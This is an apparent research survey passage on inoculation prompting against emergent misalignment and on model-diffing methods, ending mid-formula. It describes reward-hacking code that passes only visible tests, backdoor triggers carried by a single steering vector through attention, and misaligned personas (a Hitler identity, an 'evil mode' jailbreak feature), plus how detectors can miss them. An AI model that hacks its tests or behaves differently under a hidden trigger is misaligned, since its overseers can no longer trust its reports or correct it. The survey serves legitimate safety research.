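In the original emergent misalignment experiment, training on insecure code caused far less misalignment when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code. Inoculation prompting turns that observation into a training method. A developer starts with a dataset whose answers teach an unwanted behavior, leaves the answers unchanged, and adds an instruction to each training prompt that asks for the behavior or excuses it. The developer then trains the model in the usual way and removes the instruction before anyone uses the model.

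Anthropic illustrates the method with coding answers that cheat by returning whatever output passes the visible test. A model trained on these answers learns to cheat. But if every training prompt includes an instruction to write code that works only on the given test, a model trained on the same answers writes proper solutions when the instruction is removed.

The method is meant to suppress only the behavior that the training prompt describes. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues describe training a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model wrote in capitals but still answered in English.

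### Why it might work

One explanation is that the instruction excuses the behavior. On the persona selection account, a bad answer is little evidence of a bad character if the model was told to give one. An instruction like "You are a malicious, evil assistant" attributes the bad answers to a character that the prompt elicited, though it doesn't excuse them.

Another explanation is that the instruction leaves little to learn. If it already makes the original model behave like the training answers, the loss starts low and gradient descent changes the weights less. Wichers and colleagues developed the method at the same time as Tan's team. In the online discussion of the Wichers team's post, *Inoculation prompting*, a project member says they started with something like the excuse theory but gave it up. They now think the instruction makes the model behave worse than the answers in the training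 data, so fitting the data doesn't require strengthening a "reward hacking persona".

A less encouraging possibility is that the model fully learns the behavior but makes it depend on the instruction. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. Any fixed text could have this effect, even text unrelated to the behavior, and the model would then appear not to have the behavior when tested without that text.

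A small change to the toy model from the second section shows how to tell a smaller lesson from a conditional one. Let e be how strongly the instruction brings out the behavior before training, and p how strongly the model represents the instruction. Training adjusts a general tendency b and a weight v that ties the behavior to the instruction. The strength of the behavior is e + b + p·v with the instruction and b without it. Training has to raise the former to L, and gradient descent moves v by p times as much as b, so

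b = (L − e)/(1 + p²)

A large e and a large p both make b small, so a low rate of bad behavior without the instruction can't tell them apart. Other measurements can. Suppose the answers also contain a wanted trait that the instruction doesn't mention. With L = 1, and invented values of 0.8 for e and 2 for p where they apply:

| Instruction during training | Unwanted trait without it | Wanted trait without it | Unwanted trait that training adds when it is present |
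|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Irrelevant, always the same | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Relevant, constantly reworded | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Relevant, always the same | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If inoculation works by making the lesson smaller, an irrelevant instruction should do nothing, rewording should do no harm, and the wanted trait should survive. If it works by conditionalization, an irrelevant instruction should do as well as a relevant one, rewording should undo the benefit, and the wanted trait should suffer too. Restoring the instruction gives one more test, but only if the trained model is compared with the original model under the same instruction, since an order to be evil has some effect on almost any model. (The table treats constant rewording as if it left the model nothing to latch on to. In practice all the versions share a meaning.)

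The excuse theory is harder to test separately, because a request that makes an answer acceptable usually also makes it more likely. But the theory implies that if a later prompt repeats the excuse, the model should do what the excuse covers and otherwise behave well.

### Irrelevant and reworded instructions

Riché and Warncke ran these comparisons in seven setups taken from the two original papers. In one, the training answers were in French and playful, and the instruction asked for a playful response. Keeping the instruction's wording the same throughout training suppressed both the playfulness and the French. Using thousands of rewordings instead restored most of the French but increased playfulness only slightly. Irrelevant text also suppressed some traits. These results point to conditionalization, although the rewording result also shows some selectivity.

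In the other setups, rewording usually brought back the unwanted trait along with the wanted one. With insecure code, rewording removed all protection against emergent misalignment, and one irrelevant prompt gave significant protection. But when Riché and Warncke repeated the experiment with Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant prompts made both traits spread more, which neither explanation predicts. The fixed inoculation prompt also suppressed both traits in their replication, whereas Tan and colleagues report a clean separation.

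Some prompts may appear to work only because they prevent the model from learning. If the instruction asks for exactly what the answers contain, such as harmful medical advice, the loss is already about as low as it can go, and the model learns nothing, good or bad. Riché and Warncke suspect that this happened with several of the prompts that worked. They conclude that conditionalization explains part of the published effect, that the size of this part depends on the setup, and that when inoculation works well, it works mainly as intended. Each of their data points comes from a single training run.

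*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports results more favorable to the method. In three models with 6.9 billion weights, strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Instructions that asked for the trait protected better than placebo instructions, and some protection remained even when the instruction was present at test time. Pure conditionalization can't easily explain either finding.

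### Putting the instruction back

Dubiński and colleagues trained seven GPT-4.1 models on the educational control, in which users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. When the researchers wrapped each question in a note about preparing class materials "for legitimate purposes only", 7.1% of answers were misaligned. One answer to a question about gender roles was that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same wrapper. The effect was barely present in GPT-4o, where 0.3% of answers were misaligned.

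This is hard to explain with the excuse theory, since the misconduct appeared exactly where the excuse was present. Perhaps the excuse was incomplete. A real teacher's assistant would probably point out the security hole, and the training answers never did, so they may still have been some evidence of bad character.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on ordinary insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting models gave misaligned answers under that instruction and also under harmless prompts like "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code gave misaligned answers under the harmless prompts. A model can therefore tie what it learned to a much broader cue than the instruction's wording, perhaps to any system prompt that describes the assistant's character.

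Dubiński and colleagues trained ten GPT-4.1 models on the dataset built from Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". All the tests below use the distinctive answer format that triggers the persona. With no system prompt at test time, seven of the ten models gave their name as Hitler in at most 1% of answers, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. The remaining results exclude one run in which inoculation failed. When the researchers restored the instruction, the rate was close to 100%, three times the rate in models trained without inoculation.

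Other prompts worked too, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The results varied between training runs. With the prompt about being funny, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. Models trained without inoculation showed no consistent response to these prompts.

The effect on behavior was much smaller than the effect on the name. The model gave misaligned answers 11% of the time without inoculation, 6% after inoculation with no system prompt, and 13% with the instruction restored. The near-100% figure shows how firmly the name became attached to a cue, but it is weak evidence of how harmful the model was.

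An instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might gave a better result. In every run, the Hitler persona no longer appeared without a system prompt, and it appeared only under prompts very close to the instruction. One possible reason is that "adopt an unexpected character" doesn't specify which character, so the model had to learn from training to choose Hitler and to associate him with roleplay. The 20th-century instruction already limits the choice of character, so it may have left the model less to learn. Dubiński and colleagues tested only these two instructions and caution against inferring a pattern from them.

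### The model's own answers, and its reasoning

If the size of the lesson matters, conditional misalignment should be weaker when the training answers are ones the model would have given under the instruction anyway. Dubiński and colleagues told GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods and everything else truthfully. They then trained GPT-4.1 on each model's falsehoods under the same instruction, for 6,000 questions. (They dropped every answer containing a word that begins with "a", so that even GPT-4.1's own answers had something to teach it.)

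With the exact instruction restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. The model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment under a harmless variant of the instruction or under the opposite instruction. The benefit of training on a model's own answers was large for DeepSeek-V3.1 but not for Qwen3-32B. In a further test with five grades of training data, conditional misalignment was higher when the answers were less probable under the model. This is the best evidence that the gap L − e matters, though the 11.6% rate shows that even a small gap can cause misalignment.

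Including reasoning in the training text also seemed to help. After training on another model's falsehoods, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time under the restored instruction. The rate was 3.1% when the other model had reasoned before answering and the training text included that reasoning. It was 6.3% when DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on the same answers with the reasoning cut out. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a line of reasoning such as "the user wants an incorrect answer" works as a longer inoculation prompt, but this can explain only about a fifth of the improvement. The rest may come from the empty reasoning tags that remained in the text or from a difference in the answers themselves.

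### Which prompts bring the behavior back

A developer can't try every prompt, so it would help to know which ones are dangerous. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights on five kinds of harmful advice under the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% with the instruction restored.

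For each system prompt t, Kwon and colleagues took the residual stream at the last token before the answer, h(q, t), over a set of questions Q. They compared it with μ, the average at the same point over the inoculated training examples:

s(t) = (1/|Q|) Σ_q cos(h(q, t), μ)

They measured misalignment on separate questions. The rank correlation between s(t) and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. Text similarity between the two prompts, measured with a standard embedding model, correlated less strongly with that rate (0.67 and 0.51). The gap was wider when the suppressed trait was writing in capitals, with correlations of about 0.9 for similarity inside the model and slightly negative ones for text similarity. A prompt for a formal announcement can have a similar effect to an order to use capitals, even though it is worded differently.

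This is nearly the same measure that Li and colleagues used for the distance between test prompts and training data, and the correlations support their view that similarity depends on the model's own representations. The correlations may be weaker in practice, because Kwon and colleagues picked the layer where the correlation was highest and included direct requests for bad advice, which are easy to rank. The measure also requires the finished model, so developers can use it to flag suspicious prompts for testing but not to anticipate problems before training. Nobody has changed the similarity directly to see whether the behavior changes too.

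### Variants that avoid a prompt

If the problem is that users can type something close to the instruction, one remedy is to replace it with something they can't type. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train a LoRA on examples of the unwanted trait alone. They freeze its weights, attach it to the model and train a second LoRA on the mixed data. During this training, the first LoRA already supplies the bad behavior. They remove it afterward.

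The researchers tested this in nine setups. On average, the plain adapter suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than inoculation prompting did. It also worked where no prompt could, such as when the unwanted trait was answering in a cipher the model didn't yet know. In three setups where inoculation prompting left the model responsive to negated or lookalike instructions, the researchers found no new triggers created by the plain adapter, and neither did an automated search.

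A random control adapter of the same size had no effect, so the adapter must carry some trait to work. One that carried an unrelated trait somewhat reduced both the wanted and unwanted traits, so the model seems to have made them partly conditional on the adapter's presence. The adapter that carried the right trait worked best. Since an adapter contains no statement that the behavior is acceptable, this result also suggests that inoculation doesn't need one.

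The method requires an extra round of training and a dataset that isolates the bad trait, and the model loses some of the wanted trait. Versions with adjustable gates kept more of the wanted trait, but some triggers worked again. The uncertainty across the nine setups is too wide to tell how large the advantage is.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried a token with no prior meaning. Before any chat training, they trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave in a quarantine mode, marked by the token, and behave well outside it. They later finetuned the model on risky advice, using prompts that contained the token. When tested without the token, the model gave risky advice at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model that had not been trained on the documents. On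 broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 0.17 and 0.41.

Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on risky advice and about as well on the broader tests, without the 300 million tokens. The behavior also spread beyond the token, since telling the model in plain English that it was in "quarantine mode" raised the two rates to 0.51 and 0.37. The same words had no effect before the risky advice training. On the broader tests, documents about harmless habits, such as relating everything to baking, gave about two thirds as much improvement as documents about unsafe behavior, so much of the benefit there may come from plain conditionalization. The method did not work reliably on models with 30 and 550 billion weights, and using six times as many documents made it less effective.

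### Variants that correct the condition

Other methods keep the prompt and try to control what the model associates with it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly et al., 2026) assumes that a developer can find a few clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. The method pairs these with varied ordinary prompts, including negations of the inoculation prompt, and adds the inoculation prompt to all the other examples. In the main tests, clean examples were 5% of the data and were repeated until they made up a quarter of training. The inoculated examples teach the model when to misbehave, and the clean ones teach it that most other prompts, even similar ones, don't call for misbehavior. Including sound recipes among poisoned ones provides the same kind of contrast, but here the contrast is between prompts.

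The table shows the percentage of coherent answers to broad questions that were misaligned, under a standard helpful-assistant prompt.

| Training data | No inoculation | Ordinary inoculation | Stratified inoculation | Clean answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful financial advice | 76.0 | 28.5 | 12.6 | 17.4 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 33.9 | 11.0 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 59.9 | 29.3 | 10.6 | 11.7 |

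The first three columns use the same small set of clean examples. The financial figures are not very reliable, because only about 36% of the stratified models' answers were coherent enough to count, and even training on entirely clean data gave a figure of 17.4%.

Under prompts that didn't ask for the trained behavior, the average score fell from 72.9 to 29.7 out of 100 for dangerous medical advice and from 79.1 to 28.6 for harmful financial advice. Training on clean answers alone gave 19.7 and 3.9, so a good deal of the behavior still leaked. Wrongly labeling bad examples as clean raised the leakage substantially, while wrongly inoculating clean examples did little harm, so a cautious filter that labels few examples as clean is better than one that labels many.

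After stratified inoculation, the original instruction still elicits the behavior. Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened this effect by replacing some of the inoculated bad answers with good ones. The behavior under the instruction fell roughly in proportion to the share replaced, but a substantial amount remained even at one half.

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) take a model that has already been through inoculation, collect its answers without the inoculation instruction, and train it to give the same answers with the instruction present. In three models with 8 to 32 billion weights, misalignment under the instruction fell to near zero, and reworded and indirect versions of the instruction lost their effect too. Each measurement used only 40 answers (eight questions, five times each), so it could easily miss a misalignment rate of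 one or two percent.

Developers can use this method because they know their own inoculation prompt. It would be much harder to apply to an accidental cue. Consistency training can also make a model behave worse in other situations. When Gautam and colleagues used it on Gemma to stop the model becoming distressed after repeated rejection, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 0.49 to 0.87, apparently because the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging. Their application was different, but the result is a reason to test widely after training.

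### When inoculation prevents a broad disposition

The evidence suggests that inoculation prevents a broad disposition to the extent that the instruction would already lead the model to give the training answers. The model still has to learn whatever the instruction doesn't bring out, and if the instruction is the same in every example, the model can easily learn to behave that way only when the instruction is present. Riché and Warncke found that the more strongly an instruction brings out a trait before training, the better it tends to inoculate against that trait, though this doesn't fully predict how well it works.

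This may be why the method looks better in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own training answers under the instruction. MacDiarmid and colleagues report that inoculation cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in Anthropic's production training, and the company has begun using it for Claude. When they added the instruction to finished transcripts and finetuned on those, misalignment remained, especially in tasks with tools. Mallen says that general instructions work well in reinforcement learning, while supervised finetuning needs ones that describe the specific misbehavior. Someone writing an instruction for existing answers therefore has to guess what is wrong with them.

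But the production results come from tests without the instruction, so they can't rule out a disposition that appears only when the instruction is present. O'Brien and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward risky advice, then restored the instruction for testing. The inoculated models were misaligned well beyond the advice they had been trained to give. This result is also ambiguous, because the instruction told the model that it was misaligned.

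Dubiński and colleagues explain the difference another way, suggesting that inoculation works less well when pretraining has linked the behavior more strongly to bad character. They cite rates of near 100% for Hitler, up to 31% for insecure code and 11.6% for obvious lies. But the Hitler figure is how often the model gave that name, while the other two are rates of misaligned answers. The rate of misaligned answers in the Hitler case is 13%, and with that figure the order no longer fits their explanation.

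Suppressing an unwanted behavior may also not be enough to produce the desired one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested the method on problems about greatest common divisors, where a model has to reject a user's false claim and give the correct answer. Inoculation rarely produced a genuine correction, perhaps because discouraging agreement doesn't teach a model to find the mistake.

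## Where in the network the change sits

A model that misbehaves only in sea-themed conversations must have some mechanism that responds to the theme. Researchers can't tell from its answers whether finetuning built that mechanism or relied on one the original model already had. To find out, they use model diffing, which can compare the model's activations, features or weights before and after training. These comparisons don't always locate the change in the same part of the network.

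### Comparing activations, features and weights

The simplest method runs both models on the same text and subtracts their activations. If h is the residual stream at one layer and token, the difference is

δ = h(after) − h(before)

Averaging δ over many texts preserves the changes that are consistent across them, because effects that point in different directions mostly cancel. The average is a direction at a chosen layer. It can miss a behavior whose cue never appears in the texts. It also doesn't identify which weights are responsible, since a shift at layer 30 may come from an update at layer 5.

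A sparse autoencoder makes the difference between the original and finetuned models easier to interpret, as it did when OpenAI found a misaligned-persona feature. But an autoencoder has a fixed list of features. If finetuning creates something that isn't on the list, the autoencoder will miss it or represent it with features that mean something else.

A crosscoder learns one list of features for both models together, as Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues explain in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026). Each feature i has one output vector for the original model, dᵢ, and another for the finetuned model, dᵢ′. The ratio

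‖dᵢ‖ / (‖dᵢ‖ + ‖dᵢ′‖)

is near 1 for a feature that only the original model uses, near 0.5 for a shared feature and near 0 for one that only the finetuned model uses.

Standard crosscoders are poor at finding what narrow finetuning changed. They have to reconstruct activations from a few features at a time, and representing a small, rare change reduces the error much less than representing a common feature. Kassem and colleagues added a second loss for predicting the difference between the models and reserved 80% of the features for it. Their version found features that could strengthen or weaken the trained behavior in ten test models. In one misaligned model, the strongest feature responded to roleplay, seduction and manipulation, but also to cryptocurrency and risky investments, so even this method can apparently mix a character with a topic in one feature.

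*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes a simpler alternative, an autoencoder trained on δ alone.

Weights can be compared without running the models on any text. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract a matrix's original weights from its finetuned ones and split the result into a sum:

ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Here vᵢ is an input pattern that the change responds to, uᵢ is the direction it adds to the output, and σᵢ is its strength. In principle this separates the condition for a behavior from the behavior. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) translates each uᵢ into words from the model's vocabulary.

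Subtracting the original weights can greatly improve detection. Zhong and Raghunathan tested five models with backdoors, hidden triggers that bring out a bad behavior. With the subtraction, they detected the backdoor perfectly in all five. Without it, they still flagged every triggered prompt in two models but only 6% to 7% in two others. Their method does need text later, when it monitors unusual activity along the directions it has found. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) notes that the method can detect only behaviors that occur in the text used to calibrate it.

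Researchers can also copy part of one model's activations into the other while it runs, which they call patching.

| Comparison | What it can locate | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average activations | A layer and direction with a consistent shift | Changes that need a cue; the weights responsible |
| Features of an existing autoencoder | Known features that became more or less active | Anything the autoencoder has no feature for |
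| Crosscoder features | Features used by only one of the models | Small or rare changes, unless the loss favors them |
| Weights | The matrices and directions that training changed | What the change does on a given input |
| Patching | The layers or attention heads that carry a behavior | Whether training changed the weights there or earlier |

### One vector added to every token

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) examines what a LoRA update does inside Gemma 3 12B. Its tasks require the model to apply a lesson in a form it never saw in training. In one, the model learned always to pick the riskier of two options (or always the safer one), without labels showing which was which, and then had to describe its own attitude to risk. In another, it learned distances and compass directions from "City 12345" to real cities, and then had to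 identify City 12345. In a third, it saw inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name, and then had to say what the function was.

Wang and colleagues first confined LoRA to a single matrix in a single layer. In the best layer, this usually worked as well as LoRA in every layer. It worked far better on the city and function tasks, where the models with LoRA in every layer almost completely failed the wider test. Wang and colleagues think the smaller update avoids overfitting.

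They then looked at the vector that the update adds to each token. A rank-64 update can add vectors in many directions, but on 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, nearly all the added vectors lay along the same line.

This doesn't yet show that the change is constant. Wang and colleagues ignored the sign of each cosine, and a cosine ignores length, so the update could add a great deal to some tokens and almost nothing to others. The simplest case is a rank-1 update, ΔW = baᵀ. Given an input x, it adds

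b·(aᵀx)

which always lies along b, but in an amount that depends on x. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) makes the same observation about image generators. The factor aᵀx could act as a gate that opens only for certain inputs.

A second experiment ruled out that possibility. Wang and colleagues replaced the LoRA update with a single trained vector, which they added to the activations at full strength every time. The vector generalized at least as well as LoRA on every task except the backdoor task. On the risk task, they added it to the last token before the answer. On the city and function tasks, they added it only to the code name, so the experimenters chose when the vector applied.

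The vectors LoRA learned for caution were partly readable. One of them, translated into vocabulary, gave words for lowering, reducing and caution in several languages, but also "clarinet". Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents concepts such as caution and uses them on many topics, so a push toward the concept helps on the training task and also affects the model's answers on other topics. This push corresponds to the general tendency b in the toy model from the second section.

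In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on other tasks. They trained a Qwen coding model on insecure code and asked it how secure its code was. It acknowledged the problem in 85% of answers after a rank-1 update to one layer, 82% after a rank-32 update to all layers, and 87% with a single trained vector. These tests measure self-description, so they don't show that one vector would reproduce emergent misalignment. The vectors for insecure code and risky choices were nearly unrelated (cosines between −0.27 and 0.19), which is evidence against a common direction for "I behave badly".

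Such a vector may be only one of several unrelated directions that can produce the same behavior, so finding one that works doesn't prove that finetuning used it. On the function task, Wang and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds and got vectors that barely resembled each other. The learned vectors also differed from the obvious candidate, the activations for the real function's name minus those for its code name.

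### A constant vector with a conditional effect

In the backdoor task, the model had to choose risky options when a trigger appeared in the system prompt and safe ones otherwise. Wang and colleagues trained a single vector for this task, adding it to the last token whether or not the trigger was present. The model followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, even though the task seems to require a gate.

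Their explanation relies on attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. In each attention head, the current token has a query vector q, and every token j it can look back to has a key kⱼ and a value. The head takes a weighted average of the values, with weights proportional to exp(q·kⱼ), leaving out a scaling constant. If W is the matrix that produces queries, adding a vector s to the current token changes q to q + Ws. The score of token j then rises by

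(Ws)·kⱼ

This amount depends on the key. If only the trigger's key lines up with Ws, only the trigger's score rises.

In an invented example, a prompt has 21 tokens with equal attention scores, one of which is the trigger. The trigger gets 4.8% of the attention. If the added vector raises the trigger's score by 4, its share rises to 73%, and the head's output consists mostly of the trigger's value. If that value already pushes the model toward risk, the model makes the risky choice. In a prompt without the trigger, the scores stay equal and the head's output doesn't change. The vector is the same in both prompts, so the condition comes from the existing keys and values.

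Wang and colleagues tested this by restoring the original model's queries for the last token. When they did so in every layer, the trigger stopped working. They call the evidence preliminary, and it doesn't show which heads are involved or what the trigger's values contain.

Adding a vector s can change an attention head's output through the values as well as the queries. If an experimenter adds s to every token, all the values shift by the same amount. Since the attention weights sum to 1, the head's output then shifts by a fixed vector whichever tokens it attends to. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) isolates this effect for vectors that control whether a model refuses requests. This route alone can't make the effect depend on the input in that layer, so the query explanation needs testing case by case.

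The backdoor result means that a rule can be conditional in a model's behavior without a new gate in its weights, so a constant shift inside a finetuned model can have effects that vary with context. Dubiński and colleagues proposed that conditional misalignment arises because finetuning makes a general change and separate changes tied to a context. They note that Soligo and colleagues found different directions for broad and narrow misalignment, which fits the proposal. The backdoor result offers another possible explanation, which is that a single change could have different effects depending on what the prompt contains for the attention heads to use.

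Other work also suggests that triggers rely on components the model already has. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Lasnier and colleagues found that the attention heads that respond to a language-switching trigger largely overlap with the heads that normally represent the output language. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which also studies a language switch, found that the features that detect the trigger are mostly different from those that control the behavior. Deleting the feature most active on a trigger may therefore leave the behavior unchanged.

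Betley and colleagues had reported that a finetuned model can tell when it has a backdoor. But when Wang and colleagues asked their backdoored Gemma models about this, the models did worse than the original model, both when trained with LoRA and when trained with a single constant vector. The experiment therefore shows that a constant vector can carry a narrow conditional rule, but not that such a rule would also generalize.

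### Traces on unrelated text

If finetuning adds nearly the same vector everywhere, the vector should be detectable on text unrelated to the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for it in 33 finetuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty of the models had learned false facts from invented documents. Six had become misaligned after training on bad advice, six gave hints about a secret word in a game, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences.

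They ran each finetuned model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and averaged δ in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. To interpret the result, they inserted the average into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word and checked which word came out. They also added a scaled-up version to the finetuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests.

Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were related to the training data, depending on the kind of model. The cat-loving model produced "cat" and "kitty", and a model trained on risky financial advice produced "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers steered the financial model with its own trace and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it promoted high-growth stocks.

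They then had GPT-5 work out what each model had been trained on. With the traces and five questions to the models, it identified at least the broad objective in 91% of cases, compared with 39% without the traces, even with 50 questions. It got most of the details right in 30% of cases with the traces and 1% without. For the misaligned models, the traces alone revealed harmful training data or odd behavior in only three of the six cases. The subject of the training data seems easier to read from a trace than the disposition it produced.

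This success seems to conflict with the crosscoder work, where the changes from narrow finetuning were too small to find easily. Averaging probably explains the difference. A small shift hardly affects how well a crosscoder reconstructs any single token, but if it points the same way in 10,000 texts, it stands out once averaging cancels the variation between them.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. When every training example concerns cake, a model can lower its loss by representing cake all the time. To test this, they replaced each finetuned model's activations along the trace with those of the original model. The loss on the finetuning data rose in all three models tested, so the trace had been lowering it. On ordinary web text, the loss fell in the Qwen and Llama models, so the trace had been raising it there. In the Gemma model, the loss on web text rose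 slightly, about as much as when they replaced unrelated directions.

Adding texts on other subjects weakened the trace, as expected if the trace arises because all the examples share a subject. The researchers mixed 40,000 false-fact documents with up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. One web text for every ten documents reduced the trace substantially. With equal numbers, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the training subject. In a small Llama model, the trace fell to its normal background level at the lowest ratio, but the model also absorbed less of the false facts.

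### Whether the test models are typical

Developers rarely train a chat model on thousands of examples about a single subject, so we may learn little about ordinary finetuning from the traces. Minder and colleagues found few or no traces after general chat training. In models adapted to a specialist field, the traces were weaker but still partly detectable.

They also compared some of the false-fact models with the base model from before chat training. This difference included all the effects of chat training, yet the agent identified the narrow subject about as well as before. The small amount of narrow training at the end had overwhelmed the much larger and more varied training before it. They warn that models trained this way may be poor stand-ins for ordinary ones, and recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training.

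The warning applies to much of the evidence about emergent misalignment, which comes from models trained on a single kind of bad advice. It is a reason to doubt that one vector explains most of what ordinary finetuning does, or that simple diffing would work as well on a commercial model. It doesn't affect the finding that a constant vector can be enough to change a model's behavior on many topics.

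Some evidence also points the other way. Ordinary chat training combines many narrow datasets, and Murray and colleagues showed that a few hundred similar examples can leave a habit tied to a cue. Such a habit might not show up in an average over random text. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in ordinary chat removed nearly all misalignment on plain questions but left it in place under a coding template. Minder and colleagues tested mixtures only with false facts, but if mixing hides traces in the same way, their absence would not be good evidence that a model is safe.

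### Persona features in four open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied OpenAI's feature comparison to four open models. For each, they finetuned a misaligned version on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and a reference version on good answers in the same field. They ran both versions on 44 prompts and took the difference in each autoencoder feature's average activity. Comparing with the reference version instead of the original model removes shifts that come only from the field of the training data.

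Between 7% and 27% of the features shifted. The researchers examined the 200 features that increased most and the 200 that decreased most in each field. Most had no obvious connection with alignment, and many responded to particular tokens or to the structure of a conversation. But some meaningful groups of features recurred in all four models. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became more active, and features for refusal, crisis support, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active.

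To find out which features cause misalignment, the researchers picked around 30 candidates per model and steered a well-behaved version of the model with each one. For each feature, they used the steering strength that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.

| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from finetuning |
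|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The strongest feature was in Gemma 3 and responded to attempts to jailbreak an assistant into an "evil" mode. The effective features in Gemma 2 were more varied. One produced megalomaniac declarations, and another rigid rules about how men and women should behave.

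The size of a feature's shift did not predict its effect. In three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with features drawn at random from the same group of 200, and these caused almost no misalignment, at most 0.2% on average. The features that differ most between two models are therefore only candidates, and researchers can tell which ones matter only by intervening on them.

Training also weakened the ordinary assistant role, as well as adding harmful traits, since strengthening a Llama feature for that role cut the medical model's misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. Features that strongly caused misalignment were not always effective at reversing it. The strongest ones in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to restore good behavior across all three fields.

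Vetter and colleagues next searched a million web pages for text that activates the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Finetuning on these pages did not produce coherent misalignment, even when the researchers arranged them as requests and answers. GPT-4o-mini then wrote new requests and answers based on the same pages. After finetuning on these, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% after finetuning on requests and answers based on random pages. One interpretation they offer is that finetuning takes a persona from pretraining and attaches it to the assistant's role. Their comparison can't show whether finetuning also creates new features, because the autoencoders it uses have a fixed list of features.

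### Attention heads shared by misaligned models

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tried to trace the change to single attention heads. They finetuned a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on bad advice about medicine, finance or sports. For each version, they calculated a misalignment direction from misaligned and aligned answers. They then copied the output of one finetuned head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved that model's activations along the direction.

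Three of the 368 heads were among the top five in all three versions. Replacing the outputs of each version's top five heads with those from the original model reduced misalignment in all three.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

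These effects are large for five heads, but they come from only nine prompts. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between versions. With fixed answers, putting one version's head outputs into another restored 59% to 119% of the lost preference for misaligned answers.

The heads carry much of the misalignment, but finetuning may not have changed them much. A head's output depends on everything earlier layers have written, so replacing that output also undoes the effects of updates in those layers. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their method doesn't isolate the weight changes responsible.

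### Blocking and editing the weights

Nadaf's experiments show that where a change sits in the activations can differ greatly from where it sits in the weights. He found persona directions in the activations of Qwen2.5-14B, and when he deleted them throughout finetuning, the finetuned model showed no misalignment. He also tried to block the same directions in the weights.

He did this in the matrices that write to the residual stream, two in each layer. LoRA changes such a matrix by BA, and B determines which directions the change can write along. Let the columns of U be the persona directions from three layers, at most twelve in all. At every training step, he replaced the gradient of B, written ∇B, with

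(I − UUᵀ)∇B

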